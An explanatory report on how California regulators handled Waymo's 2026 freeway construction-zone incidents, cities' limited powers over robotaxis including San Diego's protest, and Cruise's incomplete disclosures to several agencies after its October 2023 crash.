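On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car came upon a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, police cars drive slowly across all the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them. A widely shared video shows the Waymo trying to get past the Highway Patrol cars, the Associated Press reports. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

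The traffic break was a different problem from the one Waymo had corrected in June. According to the company, the improved response to emergency vehicles applied when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone, so a patrol car holding back traffic on an open freeway might not have triggered it.

On 11 November the DMV restricted Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits, barring its driverless cars from every freeway in the state. The order did not become widely known until 17 November. The department found that the cars posed an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working. Its spokesperson told the public broadcaster KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the new incidents had followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions" taken after the 18 May incidents.

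To return to California freeways, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV will review the evidence and decide. This requirement is broader than the June recall's because it covers the traffic break as well as the roadworks, and it can also cover problems that nobody has reported yet.

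Waymo's cars may still carry passengers on surface streets. The company can also keep testing on freeways with trained specialists on board, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). This testing gives it a way to collect the evidence the DMV wants.

The order applied only in California, but Waymo stopped freeway trips everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

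Two more recalls followed on 19 November. One concerned the failure of Waymo's cars to stay stopped at intersections where police direct traffic by hand. Waymo had corrected that software before it filed the recall. The other concerned closed freeway lanes. Rivers reports that each recall covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet, including cars with the newer sixth-generation system.

The filing on closed lanes includes incidents that the DMV had not named. It lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, two days before the DMV acted, for a total of 11 in 40 days. In the spring, Waymo had recorded 13 in 38 days, from the first in Phoenix to the last in the Bay Area. The counts are similar, but the rate per mile may have fallen, since Waymo was running more cars by the autumn and has not published how many miles they drove on freeways.

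Most of the incidents came in clusters. If the eight include the three cars near Burlingame, as the dates suggest, 18 of the 24 incidents Waymo reported in 2026 happened on four days. When a human driver misreads a set of cones, the next driver may well not repeat the mistake, but Waymo's cars all run much the same software, so a closure that confuses one is likely to confuse others until somebody notices. A fleet with a good average record can therefore still send several cars in a row towards the same road crew.

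As of 30 November, Waymo had no permanent remedy for the closed-lane problem and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime. In early December there was still no sign that the DMV had lifted its restriction.

### Waymo's answer

Waymo said in its statement on the DMV's order that the recent incidents involved no injuries or collisions, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). The company stopped freeway driving in its other markets "in alignment with our safety-first principles" and said it was working with the DMV to resume. It described the November recalls as standard steps in its approach to safety and said the closed-lane problem arose in unusual circumstances, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

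Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, so 24 wrong turns into closed lanes in a year are few. The company says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. It twice halted freeway driving before any regulator ordered it to, and it reported harmless incidents to NHTSA. Federal crash-reporting rules probably would not have revealed the November incidents, since none involved a collision.

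But the absence of injuries is weak evidence of how dangerous the incidents were. A car travelling at speed through a lane where people are working will usually miss them, but it may kill somebody if it doesn't. With 24 incidents, Waymo could easily have been lucky. The company's overall crash record does not settle the matter either, because it averages over millions of miles without roadworks. The DMV was concerned with a particular hazard that had come back after Waymo said it had dealt with it.

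### Did the DMV provide a second check?

The state may have made up for a weak federal remedy. NHTSA accepted a recall, the recall did not solve the problem, and the DMV intervened six days after the incident on Route 101. Alternatively, the cars may have returned to the freeways too soon because neither agency was dealing with them in the summer and each could assume that the other was.

The first reading is right about November. The DMV acted quickly, used a power that NHTSA lacks, and cited the earlier failure as a reason for its decision. But it overruled Waymo's judgement, not a federal one. Waymo had designed the June remedy, judged it sufficient and acted on that judgement. Nothing in NHTSA's letter or in the recall reports shows that the agency had examined the remedy and found it adequate.

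The evidence for the second reading is thinner. Cars began returning before Waymo had told NHTSA what the remedy was, and the incidents recurred, but the documents do not show that NHTSA passed the case to the DMV or that either agency relied on the other. The DMV may have reviewed Waymo's changes privately during the summer. Its reference to "prior restrictions" might mean that it had imposed its own, although Waymo's recall reports mention only restrictions by the company's own committee.

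It is hard to judge whether the cars returned too soon, even though the problem recurred. The incidents that Waymo listed in November start on 1 October, more than three months after the first cars went back. If there were no earlier incidents, another month of testing in the summer might have found nothing. But if Waymo only began counting on 1 October, there may have been earlier incidents that would have given a warning. Waymo has not explained the date, and outsiders cannot tell which is true without its records from July to September.

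What does stand out is who had the authority to end each stop.

| Freeway stop in 2026 | Who ordered it | What had to happen before the cars returned |
|---|---|---|
| April, Phoenix | Waymo | Waymo had to make operational changes |
| May, all freeway markets | Waymo | Waymo had to find and address the root causes |
| November, California | DMV | Waymo must satisfy the DMV that its corrections work |
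| November, other states | Waymo | Waymo must complete its own evaluation |

In April and May, the company decided when to stop and when to start again. It stopped promptly both times, and the second stop lasted until it had written and installed new software. Each time, however, the company judged its own correction, and it wanted to resume its freeway service.

The DMV could have changed this in May. Its power to restrict a permit had taken effect on 28 April, three weeks before the Bay Area incidents, and it could also have suspended the cars because they were under recall. Waymo had already stopped, so an order would not have affected traffic that week, but Waymo would have had to show the DMV its evidence before resuming in June. The gap seems to exist because the DMV didn't use a power it had.

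The DMV had reason to hold back because the power was new and Waymo was cooperating. Companies may also become slower to pause voluntarily if regulators respond to every pause with a formal order. But the DMV could have addressed this concern by adopting Waymo's own restriction as its order and adding only that the department must agree before the restriction ended. This would have done little more than delay a company that was confident in its remedy.

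The November order is a stronger check, but its value will depend on what the DMV accepts as proof. The department has not published a passing standard, such as a number of closures that the cars must handle without error. Waymo will describe the same new software to NHTSA in its recall report and to the DMV in its request to return. If the DMV reads only a similar description, both agencies will be relying on Waymo's assurance. The DMV would learn more from the results of the supervised freeway tests, especially if it chose some of the closures itself.

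The DMV's protection also applies only in California. The first six incidents happened in Phoenix, where only Waymo's own decision keeps its cars off the freeways. Unless Arizona, Texas or Florida intervenes, Waymo can return cars to freeways in those states once its own evaluation satisfies it, even if California's DMV is not satisfied. Only NHTSA has authority in all of these states, and its rules allow Waymo to make that decision first and report on the remedy afterwards.

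## Why can California cities not regulate robotaxis?

When Waymo's cars kept driving into freeway roadworks, California's DMV could order them off the freeways. A city with similar trouble on its own streets can only tell the cars to stay out of an area during an emergency. It doesn't issue robotaxi permits, and it can't limit the fleet or block the service. Cities have been asking the state for such powers since 2020. So far they have won a much smaller one, which from July 2028 will let a city attorney sue a company that is too slow to deal with a stranded car.

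### How state law shuts cities out

California's constitution lets cities make local rules that do not conflict with state law, but two provisions prevent them from regulating robotaxis. The Vehicle Code applies uniformly across the state, and cities may not pass ordinances on the matters it covers unless it expressly allows them to. The code authorizes the DMV to issue permits for autonomous vehicles and does not allow cities to add their own. The constitution also bars cities from regulating anything the legislature has placed under the CPUC, which includes charter-party carriers such as Waymo. When the law of a higher level of government displaces that of a lower one, lawyers call it preemption.

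The CPUC could still have given cities a role by requiring the affected city's consent before granting approval, as it does with airports, but it declined to do so in its 2020 Deployment Decision.

Cities keep their ordinary powers over streets. They can create bus lanes, set parking rules and close a road for a marathon, and robotaxis must comply like any other car. But these rules apply to traffic in general, so a city cannot use them to keep out one company whose cars stall too often.

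For anything more, a city depends on the company to cooperate voluntarily. The Los Angeles Department of Transportation's *Laws and Regulations Governing the Use of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a working group in which city departments meet Waymo. The department tells the company about road closures and asks it to keep its cars away from certain events. Waymo acknowledges these messages, but the department cannot confirm that the company fully complies. The city has also asked companies where their cars go, how long they sit idle and whether they obey speed limits, but no local rule requires them to answer. With the 2028 Olympics approaching, the department was unsure whether companies would voluntarily accept even temporary restrictions.

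### Taxis, scooters and airports

Cities have far more power over ordinary taxis, which local governments license. The San Diego Metropolitan Transit System (MTS) administers taxis and other for-hire vehicles for ten cities, according to the local public broadcaster KPBS (2026). Cities can also regulate how people ride and park rental scooters, because the Vehicle Code expressly allows it. Los Angeles issues permits for taxis and rental scooters and tracks them in near real time through a shared data system, which robotaxi companies do not have to join.

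The difference comes from how the ride is booked and has little to do with software. A robotaxi booked through an app counts as a prearranged car, like a limousine. Cities had already failed to win authority over Uber and Lyft, which the CPUC also regulates. They cannot license robotaxis either, and a robotaxi that is in the way has no driver who can be told to move it.

Airports are the main exception. Under the CPUC's general rules, charter-party carriers, including robotaxi companies, need an airport's permission to serve it. Los Angeles's airport operator, a city department, usually grants access through a licence agreement, and the transport department has advised it on what data it could collect from robotaxi companies. The city can therefore set conditions for airport access, such as sharing data, that it cannot set for service on its streets.

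The CPUC's Track 1A proposal of September 2026 kept this airport veto. Baker proposed that companies submit the airport's written permission and that CPUC staff post it online, as San Francisco's airport had asked. Before serving its first airport without a driver, a company would also have to explain in its Passenger Safety Plan how it would handle the risks there. Baker did not adopt Los Angeles's request for figures on airport trips and congestion, or San Francisco taxi workers' request for a moratorium. When the commissioners opened airports more widely to robotaxis, they still required the airport's consent.

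Some cities, however, do not control their airports. ABC 10 News reported that the MTS board supported an outright ban on driverless cars at San Diego International Airport. A separate public authority runs that airport, so the board could only request a ban.

### San Francisco's objections, from 2020 to the courts

San Francisco asked for a local say while the CPUC was preparing the Deployment Decision. The commission refused to give cities a veto because, according to Waymo's later summary, a veto would create a "patchwork of local regulations". The refusal also kept cities from raising the point later in a protest against a particular company's application, because a protest cannot reopen settled policy.

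San Francisco then argued on safety grounds. While driverless service was still new, the city told the commission that the cars' interference with fire crews posed "a continuing threat to passenger and public safety". It wanted expansion to pause until the commission had made sure that the interference was over. The city said it hoped automated driving would make its streets safer, but it objected to letting the service grow before the companies dealt with the fire department's problems.

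On 10 August 2023 the commissioners voted three to one to approve paid driverless service by Waymo and Cruise. The CPUC's staff later cited the two resolutions as finding that objections like San Diego's concerned policy and did not belong in the advice letter process. But a report that a car has blocked a fire engine is evidence about how the service works, even if it is used to argue for a policy. The commission's test left little room for such evidence, because a company passed if it met the requirements of the Deployment Decision.

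Later that August, the DMV negotiated the 50% cut in Cruise's fleet after the company's cars had blocked emergency crews. These events supported the city's warning, at least about Cruise. The DMV did not ask Waymo for a similar cut, so the warning may have been too broad in including Waymo.

San Francisco challenged the Waymo approval. The CPUC modified its resolution in November 2023 but did not withdraw it, and the approval survived in court in *City and County of San Francisco v. Public Utilities Commission* (2025). The lawsuit was always unlikely to win local control. California courts review whether the CPUC stayed within its powers, followed the law and supported its decision with findings, but they do not hear new evidence on whether the cars are safe. Even if San Francisco had won, the CPUC would probably have issued a new decision, since a court could not give the city a permit power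 that the legislature had withheld.

### What the legislature refused and what it passed

Cities' remaining option was the legislature, where Dave Cortese, a state senator from San José, introduced SB 915 in January 2024 to let local governments regulate autonomous vehicles. San Francisco passed a resolution supporting the bill that March, according to the Teamsters (2024), a union that represents many professional drivers. The bill also appealed to smaller places on the Peninsula south of San Francisco, where Waymo planned to expand. Cities and counties there wanted more control over the expansion, according to the Mountain View Voice's *Robotaxis face roadblocks in quest to expand services into the Peninsula* (2024).

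Cortese withdrew the bill that year. California Insider's *California Bill Allowing Local Regulation of Driverless Cars Is Amended, Then Shelved* reports that members of the Transportation Committee shared some of the concerns about state regulation but did not think handing control to local governments was the solution. By then, according to Los Angeles's transport department, SB 915 would have covered only cities with more than 250,000 people. That would have excluded every city on the Peninsula except San Francisco. Los Angeles could have regulated Waymo, but Santa Monica and Beverly Hills, which were in the same service area, could not have.

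Cortese's next attempt, SB 1246, left permits with the state and focused on what companies must do when their cars cause problems. The Los Angeles City Council backed it in April 2026. The libertarian Reason Foundation opposed it in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*, arguing that it would interfere with rules the DMV had already put through three rounds of public comment. The Assembly passed it 65 to 11, and the governor signed it on 30 September 2026.

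Under the final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), city attorneys and county counsel will be able to sue a company for up to $5,000 each time it fails in its duty to send a technician or to warn local authorities of a fleetwide failure. They can seek up to $10,000 for each car that obstructs emergency work for more than 30 minutes after an official has asked for a technician. Any penalty goes to the city or county that sued.

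For the first time, cities will be able to win damages from a robotaxi company without waiting for the DMV. But this remedy is narrow. A court may consider causes outside the company's control, and a company would surely cite the loss of power after an event like San Francisco's outage. The version that the Los Angeles City Council (2026) endorsed would also have allowed a permit to be suspended or revoked after three or more violations of the staffing and response rules. The final act has no such provision, so a city can win damages repeatedly without affecting the company's permit.

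The legislature accepted part of the cities' account of the problem. It declared in the act that neither the DMV nor the CPUC "is charged with comprehensively balancing the full range of public interests" that robotaxis affect, but it did not give that job to anyone else.

### San Diego's protest

San Diego's campaign against Waymo began in the MTS's taxi advisory committee. On 19 November 2025, two weeks after Waymo announced that it was coming, the committee voted to recommend that the agency's board tell both state regulators that it opposes driverless cars (Times of San Diego, 2025). The DMV approved Waymo's new territory two days later.

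On 15 January 2026, almost eight weeks after the DMV's approval, the MTS board considered the recommendation and passed a resolution by 12 votes to 1. The resolution called on the state to restore "the right of communities to vote on whether autonomous vehicles may operate", according to Times of San Diego (2026), and the board planned formal protests to the DMV and the CPUC.

In its protest to the CPUC, the MTS warned that stalled cars could delay buses, trolleys and transport for disabled passengers. It also argued that the service would harm the taxi trade and that local governments should have a say. The taxi committee protested separately over jobs and small businesses.

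CPUC staff ruled all of this out of scope, leaving road safety to the DMV and the rest to the commission's open rulemaking. They did not decide whether a Waymo car was likely to stop on the tracks or what it would do next. This is odd, because the CPUC also regulates rail transit safety in California, including San Diego's trolleys, and has authority over rail crossings. Staff did not mention that role when they dismissed the trolley operator's protest.

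Waymo began public rides in San Diego on 1 September, according to ABC 10 News' *Waymo welcomes first San Diego riders starting Tuesday* (2026). On 14 September the city council unanimously urged the state to let cities decide "if and how" driverless cars operate, as Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026) put it. This was a request to the state and changed nothing about the service, though some headlines described it as a resolution to regulate Waymo.

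### The car on the trolley tracks

On 17 November 2026, the day news of the freeway ban spread, a driverless Waymo became stranded on the trolley tracks at a crossing near the County Center/Little Italy station in downtown San Diego. According to The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*, the gates were down and the warning lights were flashing when the car reversed through the gate arm to get clear, damaging the barrier. A train was approaching, according to the entry's headline, but there is no report that one hit the car.

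The entry relies on three press reports and links to no document from a regulator. It doesn't explain why the car stopped there or establish whether the software reversed the car on its own or on a remote assistant's advice. Once the car was on the tracks, breaking a gate arm may have been the right choice, and a careful human driver should do the same in that position. Stopping on the crossing was the more important failure.

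The incident partly supports the transit agency's warning about blocked tracks. The car got stuck, but it freed itself, and nobody has reported a long delay to the trolleys. One incident in the first eleven weeks of public service is weak evidence of how often robotaxis will get stuck there, or whether human drivers get stuck more often.

If the car backed out under its own control, Waymo may not have to report the incident as a vehicle immobilization under the DMV's April 2026 rules, although it might still have to report the damaged barrier as a crash. The next day, local transport officials again called for more local control (Murga, 2026, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*).

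### The case for local control

Cities know things about their streets that the state does not ask about when it approves robotaxis. For example, a transit agency knows which crossings back up when an event ends, and a fire department knows which narrow street it needs to keep open. In 2025 Waymo's DMV permit allowed it to drive at any hour and any speed across whole counties.

Cities also bear the consequences when something goes wrong with robotaxis. Conklin (2026), who lobbies for the League of California Cities, writes in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* that dispatchers waited up to 53 minutes for the company's help during San Francisco's outage. The company collects the fares, but the city's dispatchers, police and bus passengers lose the time. This gives the company less reason to prevent such problems, and neither state permit requires it to compensate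 the people affected.

Supporters of the technology have made the demand too. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, had championed Waymo, but in July 2026 he warned the state that stalled cars could block emergency crews. Hatlestad (2026), a San Diego climate campaigner, reports the mayor's demand as "Prove it before you deploy it" in the article *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*. Hatlestad adds that Waymo withholds from the public much of what it reports to the CPUC, including how long its cars stand still. Without those records, cities struggle to prove the harm they want the state to address.

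### The case against it

City-by-city regulation suits a transport service poorly because trips cross city boundaries. In 2025 Waymo's Los Angeles service covered about 120 square miles, including Los Angeles, Santa Monica, Culver City, Inglewood and Beverly Hills. If each city could set its own terms, one council's refusal might prevent a passenger from finishing an ordinary trip across town. Each city would also have to evaluate the same driving software, and few could afford the engineers to do it well.

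A local veto could also protect taxi companies at the expense of passengers. The MTS regulates taxis, and its taxi committee started the San Diego campaign. The president of the taxi workers' union told KPBS that Waymo was "not fair competition". Drivers' livelihoods are a legitimate public concern, but separate from blocked tracks. When the same body raises both, a regulator cannot easily tell whether safety improvements would end its opposition.

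Delaying robotaxis may also lead to deaths. If even half of the safety advantage that Waymo claims over human drivers is real, and people take robotaxis instead of driving or riding with human drivers, a city that keeps robotaxis out will have more road injuries than it otherwise would. Mothers Against Drunk Driving and the California Bicycle Coalition supported Waymo's expansion partly for this reason. Groups for blind people supported it because robotaxis let their members travel alone. The people who would benefit from the service are spread out and may not know they would benefit, while taxi drivers know they stand to lose from it, so a city council is likely to hear more from the drivers.

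These objections are strong against the veto San Diego wants, but much weaker against smaller powers. Robotaxis already keep to mapped areas and can follow different limits in different places, probably more reliably than human drivers do, so a local closure or a no-stopping zone around a fire station need not create a noticeable patchwork of rules. In 2025, Los Angeles's transport department proposed a resolution closer to this, which sought data on crashes and immobilizations, standard plans for emergency crews, and control over parking and road pricing. None of these would let a city block the service to protect its taxis.

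### Did anyone have to answer a safety objection?

The agency that runs San Diego's trolleys gave a specific warning about them. A city or transit agency can send such a warning to several recipients, whose duties to respond differ.

| Where the objection goes | What it can cover | Duty to answer |
|---|---|---|
| DMV, about a deployment permit | Anything, by letter | Apparently none; the permit rules have no protest procedure like the CPUC's |
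| CPUC staff, about an advice letter | Errors in the letter, or conflicts with the law or earlier orders | On those grounds only |
| CPUC rulemaking | General policy, on the issues the commission selects | On those issues, for all companies at once |
| State appeal courts | Legal errors by the CPUC | On the law, but not on whether the cars are safe |
| NHTSA, by a defect petition | A safety defect in the vehicle | Yes; it must grant or deny the petition and publish its reasons if it refuses |

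No state body was required to tell the MTS whether stalled Waymos endangered its trolleys. The DMV could have considered the question, but it had approved the territory before the MTS board voted. CPUC staff replied only that the question was outside their review. They referred the local-control argument to a rulemaking that had not yet taken it up. The first group of issues in that rulemaking included airports, restoring permits and children riding alone, but not city powers over ordinary streets.

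NHTSA, a federal agency, is the only agency with a clear duty to answer. Under federal law, anyone may petition it to investigate a vehicle defect, and it has 120 days to decide, although it often takes longer. The MTS could argue that software that stops a car on a rail crossing is defective. But NHTSA would consider the car, not whether San Diego's crossings were a suitable place to deploy it, and the service would continue while the agency decided.

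The state could close this gap without giving cities a veto by requiring the DMV to publish a reasoned reply to local safety objections before it approves a new area. The DMV would still make the decision, for the whole state and without regard to taxi fares. Under this rule, the MTS would have had to present evidence about particular crossings, and Waymo would have had to explain what its cars do there. That might have delayed the San Diego approval by some weeks, far less than the CPUC's own review, which did not address the question.

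## What happened when Cruise reported one crash to several agencies?

In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi badly injured a woman in San Francisco. Every agency with a stake in robotaxis wanted to know what had happened, and Cruise briefed them all within a day. The car had dragged the woman for about 20 feet, but most of the agencies did not learn this from the briefings.

### The expansion and the fleet cut of August 2023

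The agencies had already reached different conclusions about Cruise that summer. On 10 August 2023, the CPUC allowed Cruise to expand the paid driverless service it had begun in June 2022, despite San Francisco's objections. The commissioners approved the request in *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) because Cruise had met the requirements of the Deployment Decision and submitted a complete Passenger Safety Plan.

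The next evening, about ten Cruise cars stalled in the city's North Beach district and blocked traffic. On 17 August, another Cruise car collided with a fire truck that was heading to an emergency. The following day, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the department investigated, and Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

The CPUC let Cruise's service grow, and eight days later the DMV, another state agency, wanted it cut in half. The decisions did not strictly conflict, because the CPUC had checked whether Cruise met the conditions for carrying passengers, while the DMV was reacting to how the cars drove. The CPUC had made no finding about Cruise's driving, so it had nothing to revise, and its approval stayed in force while the fleet shrank. According to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney applauds DMV decision* (2023), the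 city had asked the CPUC to apply a safety test as well before any expansion.

The DMV could act quickly in August because the failures had happened in public, but in October the clearest evidence was a video that belonged to Cruise.

### The crash of 2 October

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, a woman was crossing at 5th and Market Streets against a red light when a Nissan with a human driver hit her. The impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane, and the Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked hard, ran her over and stopped. It then drove about 20 feet with her underneath, reaching 7 miles per hour, according to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023). She survived.

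The software had misclassified the impact as a side collision and was pulling the car out of traffic, which is normally a sensible way to reach a minimal risk condition. But it had not detected that anyone was under the car. The car could have kept going for up to 100 feet, and stopped sooner only because the system detected interference with a wheel.

The fullest account of the next three weeks comes from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and its owner, General Motors, hired to investigate. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the CPUC. The lawyers collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors, but no regulators.

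They found that Cruise knew about the dragging before it briefed any official. At 3:45 a.m. on 3 October, an engineer told colleagues on the company's chat system that the car had moved with the woman beneath it. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. meeting where the dragging was discussed. At 6:28 a.m., employees received the full 45-second video, which showed nine camera views.

Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting early news reports that had blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan. Well into the afternoon, the company's press staff kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman, though senior members of the team knew this was wrong. Cruise planned to play the full video for officials and wait for questions, an approach employees described with the phrase "the video speaks for itself".

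### What Cruise told each body

Quinn Emanuel and the agencies agree on most of the sequence, though not on everything Cruise showed or offered to show.

| Body | When Cruise made contact | What Cruise showed or wrote | Did Cruise disclose the dragging? | How the omission came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | 3 October: message at about 12:45 a.m., video call at 9:05 a.m. | Full video, played twice over a poor connection | Not in words | The mayor's adviser noticed the car move again but did not ask about dragging |
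| NHTSA | 3 October: email at 7:25 a.m., video call at 10:30 a.m. | A video that cut out; the full video at 1:40 p.m.; crash reports that day and about a week later | In the video file, but not in a crash report until 3 November | NHTSA's staff saw it in the file |
| DMV, with the Highway Patrol | 3 October: voicemail at 12:45 a.m., meeting at 11:30 a.m. | An email summary; a video whose ending is in dispute; the full video on 13 October | Not in words | Another government agency told the DMV |
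| CPUC | 3 October: text at 12:46 a.m., phone call at about 12:30 p.m. | A spoken account; written answers and the full video on 19 October | Not on the call; on 19 October in the video only | The CPUC's request for information produced the video |
| City transport agency, police and fire department | Police at the scene; video call with all three at 3:30 p.m. on 3 October | A short clip for the police; then the full video, several times, without interruption | Yes, when officials asked | A fire official saw the car move again and asked about it |

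Before the call, NHTSA wrote to Cruise that it wanted to discuss the car's movements after the impact and whether the system could tell that someone was trapped. Cruise's staff met to prepare an answer, and notes from the meeting record a company lawyer's view that the second movement was the "biggest issue candidly". But the engineer playing the video from home had connection trouble, and NHTSA did not see the end of it. Nobody from Cruise described the missing part. When someone on the call remarked that a car should never move while a person is trapped beneath it, Cruise's staff did not say that their car had done so.

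Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon and filed its first crash report about an hour later. The form called for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", but Cruise's description ended before the car moved again. A second report, which Quinn Emanuel dates to 10 October and NHTSA's *Consent Order* to 11 October, also left out the dragging. The paralegal who drafted both reports told investigators that he had not known about the dragging when he filed the first. Cruise's lawyers edited that report without adding it, and apparently no lawyer read the second. Cruise described the dragging in an update on 3 November, after General Motors urged it to.

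The California DMV and Cruise still disagree about what happened at their 3 October meeting. The DMV wrote that the video it saw ended at the car's first stop. All but one of the Cruise employees who attended told Quinn Emanuel that their colleague had played the full version, though with interruptions. A search of the engineer's computer did not resolve the question. Cruise's account gets some support from the next showing, on 13 October, when the company presented a different video with six camera views. According to Cruise employees, a DMV official said this was not the video the department had seen and asked for the nine-camera version. That suggests Cruise had opened the right file on 3 October, but it doesn't show that the video played to the end.

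Either way, Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging to the DMV. Employees later told investigators, partly at second hand, that a colleague who was in the meeting was relieved that the department had not noticed it.

The CPUC received the least information on 3 October. In its *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023), it alleged that Cruise's representative told a CPUC analyst by phone that the car had stopped immediately on impact. The representative says he offered to play the video and she declined. She denied this in a sworn statement. Messages Cruise employees sent before the dispute support his account, but offering to show the video would not have corrected a false description of the crash.

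These conversations mattered more than they should have because of a gap in the reporting rules. The CPUC required companies to send it every report that the DMV's regulations called for. But Cruise had concluded that the DMV's detailed collision form covered only cars on a testing permit, and this car was operating under a deployment permit. Cruise did not file the form, so the CPUC received no copy. Under Cruise's reading of the rules, it owed a written description of the crash only to NHTSA.

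The city got the clearest account, although it had no power over Cruise's permits. Some Cruise staff had been reluctant to show the transport agency any video because they feared it would leak. When the full video played properly, officials quickly saw that the car had moved again, and Cruise confirmed it. Two of the four Cruise employees on the call were watching the full video for the first time, and one described the second movement as "a jolt of lightning".

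### When did the agencies compare notes?

The agencies' documents show at least two exchanges between agencies. The California DMV wrote that it learned of the second movement only "via discussion with another government agency", which it did not name. NHTSA and the three city agencies had all received or seen the full video by the end of 3 October, so any of them could have been the source. The CPUC is an unlikely source because it had no video until 19 October.

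The DMV did not say when this conversation took place, but it was probably by 10 October. That day, the department asked Cruise for footage from a minute before the impact until the police told Cruise's remote staff to disable the car. It would have had little reason to ask for so much footage if it had thought the car simply stopped.

The second exchange was on 11 October, when the CPUC's licensing staff met the DMV and learned that the DMV was trying to get a longer video. The CPUC's enforcement staff had already requested video from Cruise on 5 October, giving it two weeks to answer. Cruise took the full two weeks, and its written answer said that the car had pulled out of the lane but omitted that it had dragged the woman with it.

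By then the dragging was public. Aaron Peskin, the president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, described it to a Forbes reporter on 4 October, and the magazine published the story two days later. Quinn Emanuel did not establish how Peskin knew, but officials from three city agencies had watched the video the day before he spoke to the reporter. The article may have been part of the reason the DMV asked for more footage.

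### Why the DMV and the CPUC suspended Cruise separately

On 24 October the DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits, one for deployment and one for testing. It gave two reasons for suspending the deployment permit. The car's second movement suggested that Cruise's vehicles might not respond safely when a pedestrian was involved in a crash, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information by failing to mention that movement. The department could have suspended the permit for the car's behaviour alone, so it might have done so even if Cruise had fully disclosed the movement on 3 October.

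The California DMV's suspension barred Cruise's driverless cars from public roads, with or without passengers, but the company could still test with safety drivers. The *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date. To get its permits back, Cruise had to explain what caused the crash and why it had not shared complete footage at first, and show that it had tested its corrections.

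Cruise lost its CPUC authorisation for driverless passenger service at the same time, because that authorisation depends on the DMV's permission. The commission did not have to decide anything about the crash. It opened its own case only on 1 December, to examine whether Cruise had misled the commission by leaving out the dragging and misled the public by claiming in a blog post that it had "proactively shared information".

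The CPUC also warned that it could suspend or revoke Cruise's carrier permit even if the DMV restored the company's permission to drive. Cruise could therefore have persuaded the DMV that its cars were safe and still been unable to charge for rides because the CPUC did not trust the company.

### The penalties

NHTSA had no permit to suspend. On 16 October it opened a preliminary evaluation of how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. It cited four incidents, two of which it knew about only from social media. Cruise recalled its software in early November, and three authorities imposed financial penalties on the company in 2024.

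| Date | Authority | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | DMV | Suspension of the deployment and driverless testing permits |
| 24 October 2023 | CPUC | Automatic suspension of driverless passenger service |
| 2 November 2023 | NHTSA | Recall of 950 driving systems, filed by Cruise |
| 20 June 2024 | CPUC | $112,500 penalty and new collision reporting |
| 26 September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of extra reporting |
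| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year agreement |

The CPUC's penalty was small because of the law it used. Cruise first offered $75,000. The CPUC's judge asked why Cruise should not pay $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which it had withheld the full facts, and the company agreed to pay that total, $112,500. This was the maximum under one provision for passenger carriers, though Claims Journal (2024) described it as the most the commission could impose. The commission had also cited a law on public utilities that allows up to $100,000 per offence, which is how Liedtke (2023) arrived at a possible total of $1.5 million.

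NHTSA penalized Cruise for the two incomplete crash reports. Under the settlement, Cruise also had to report every 90 days on where its cars drove, what traffic violations it knew of, how it had changed its software and how it measured safety. When Cruise reviewed its older crash reports, it found four more that lacked necessary details, though none of those crashes had caused a severe injury.

Federal prosecutors went further and treated the first report as a crime. In *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California states that the company accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Cruise did so under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file a charge but do not pursue it if the company keeps to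 the terms.

This admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion, ten months earlier, that the evidence did not establish any intent to mislead regulators. The law firm was working for Cruise and General Motors. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm's report covers Cruise's dealings with regulators at length but barely mentions its dealings with General Motors. On the other hand, a company may accept a charge to end a case, and the prosecutors acknowledged that Cruise had tried to show NHTSA the dragging and had sent the video the same day. The admission is good evidence that the problem with Cruise's written report was more than a clerical error, but it does not prove that Cruise planned to deceive all the agencies.

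The three payments total about $2.1 million, but losing the permits hurt Cruise far more. Within days, Cruise paused driverless service in every other market. General Motors replaced nearly all of Cruise's management and laid off almost a quarter of its staff, according to Fortune (2024).

### Did having several agencies help or hurt?

Dealing with each agency separately made it easier for Cruise to leave things out. It sent different employees to different meetings, put nobody in charge of the overall effort, and never brought the teams together to compare what officials had seen. An agency that received an incomplete account had no quick way to learn that another had received a fuller one.

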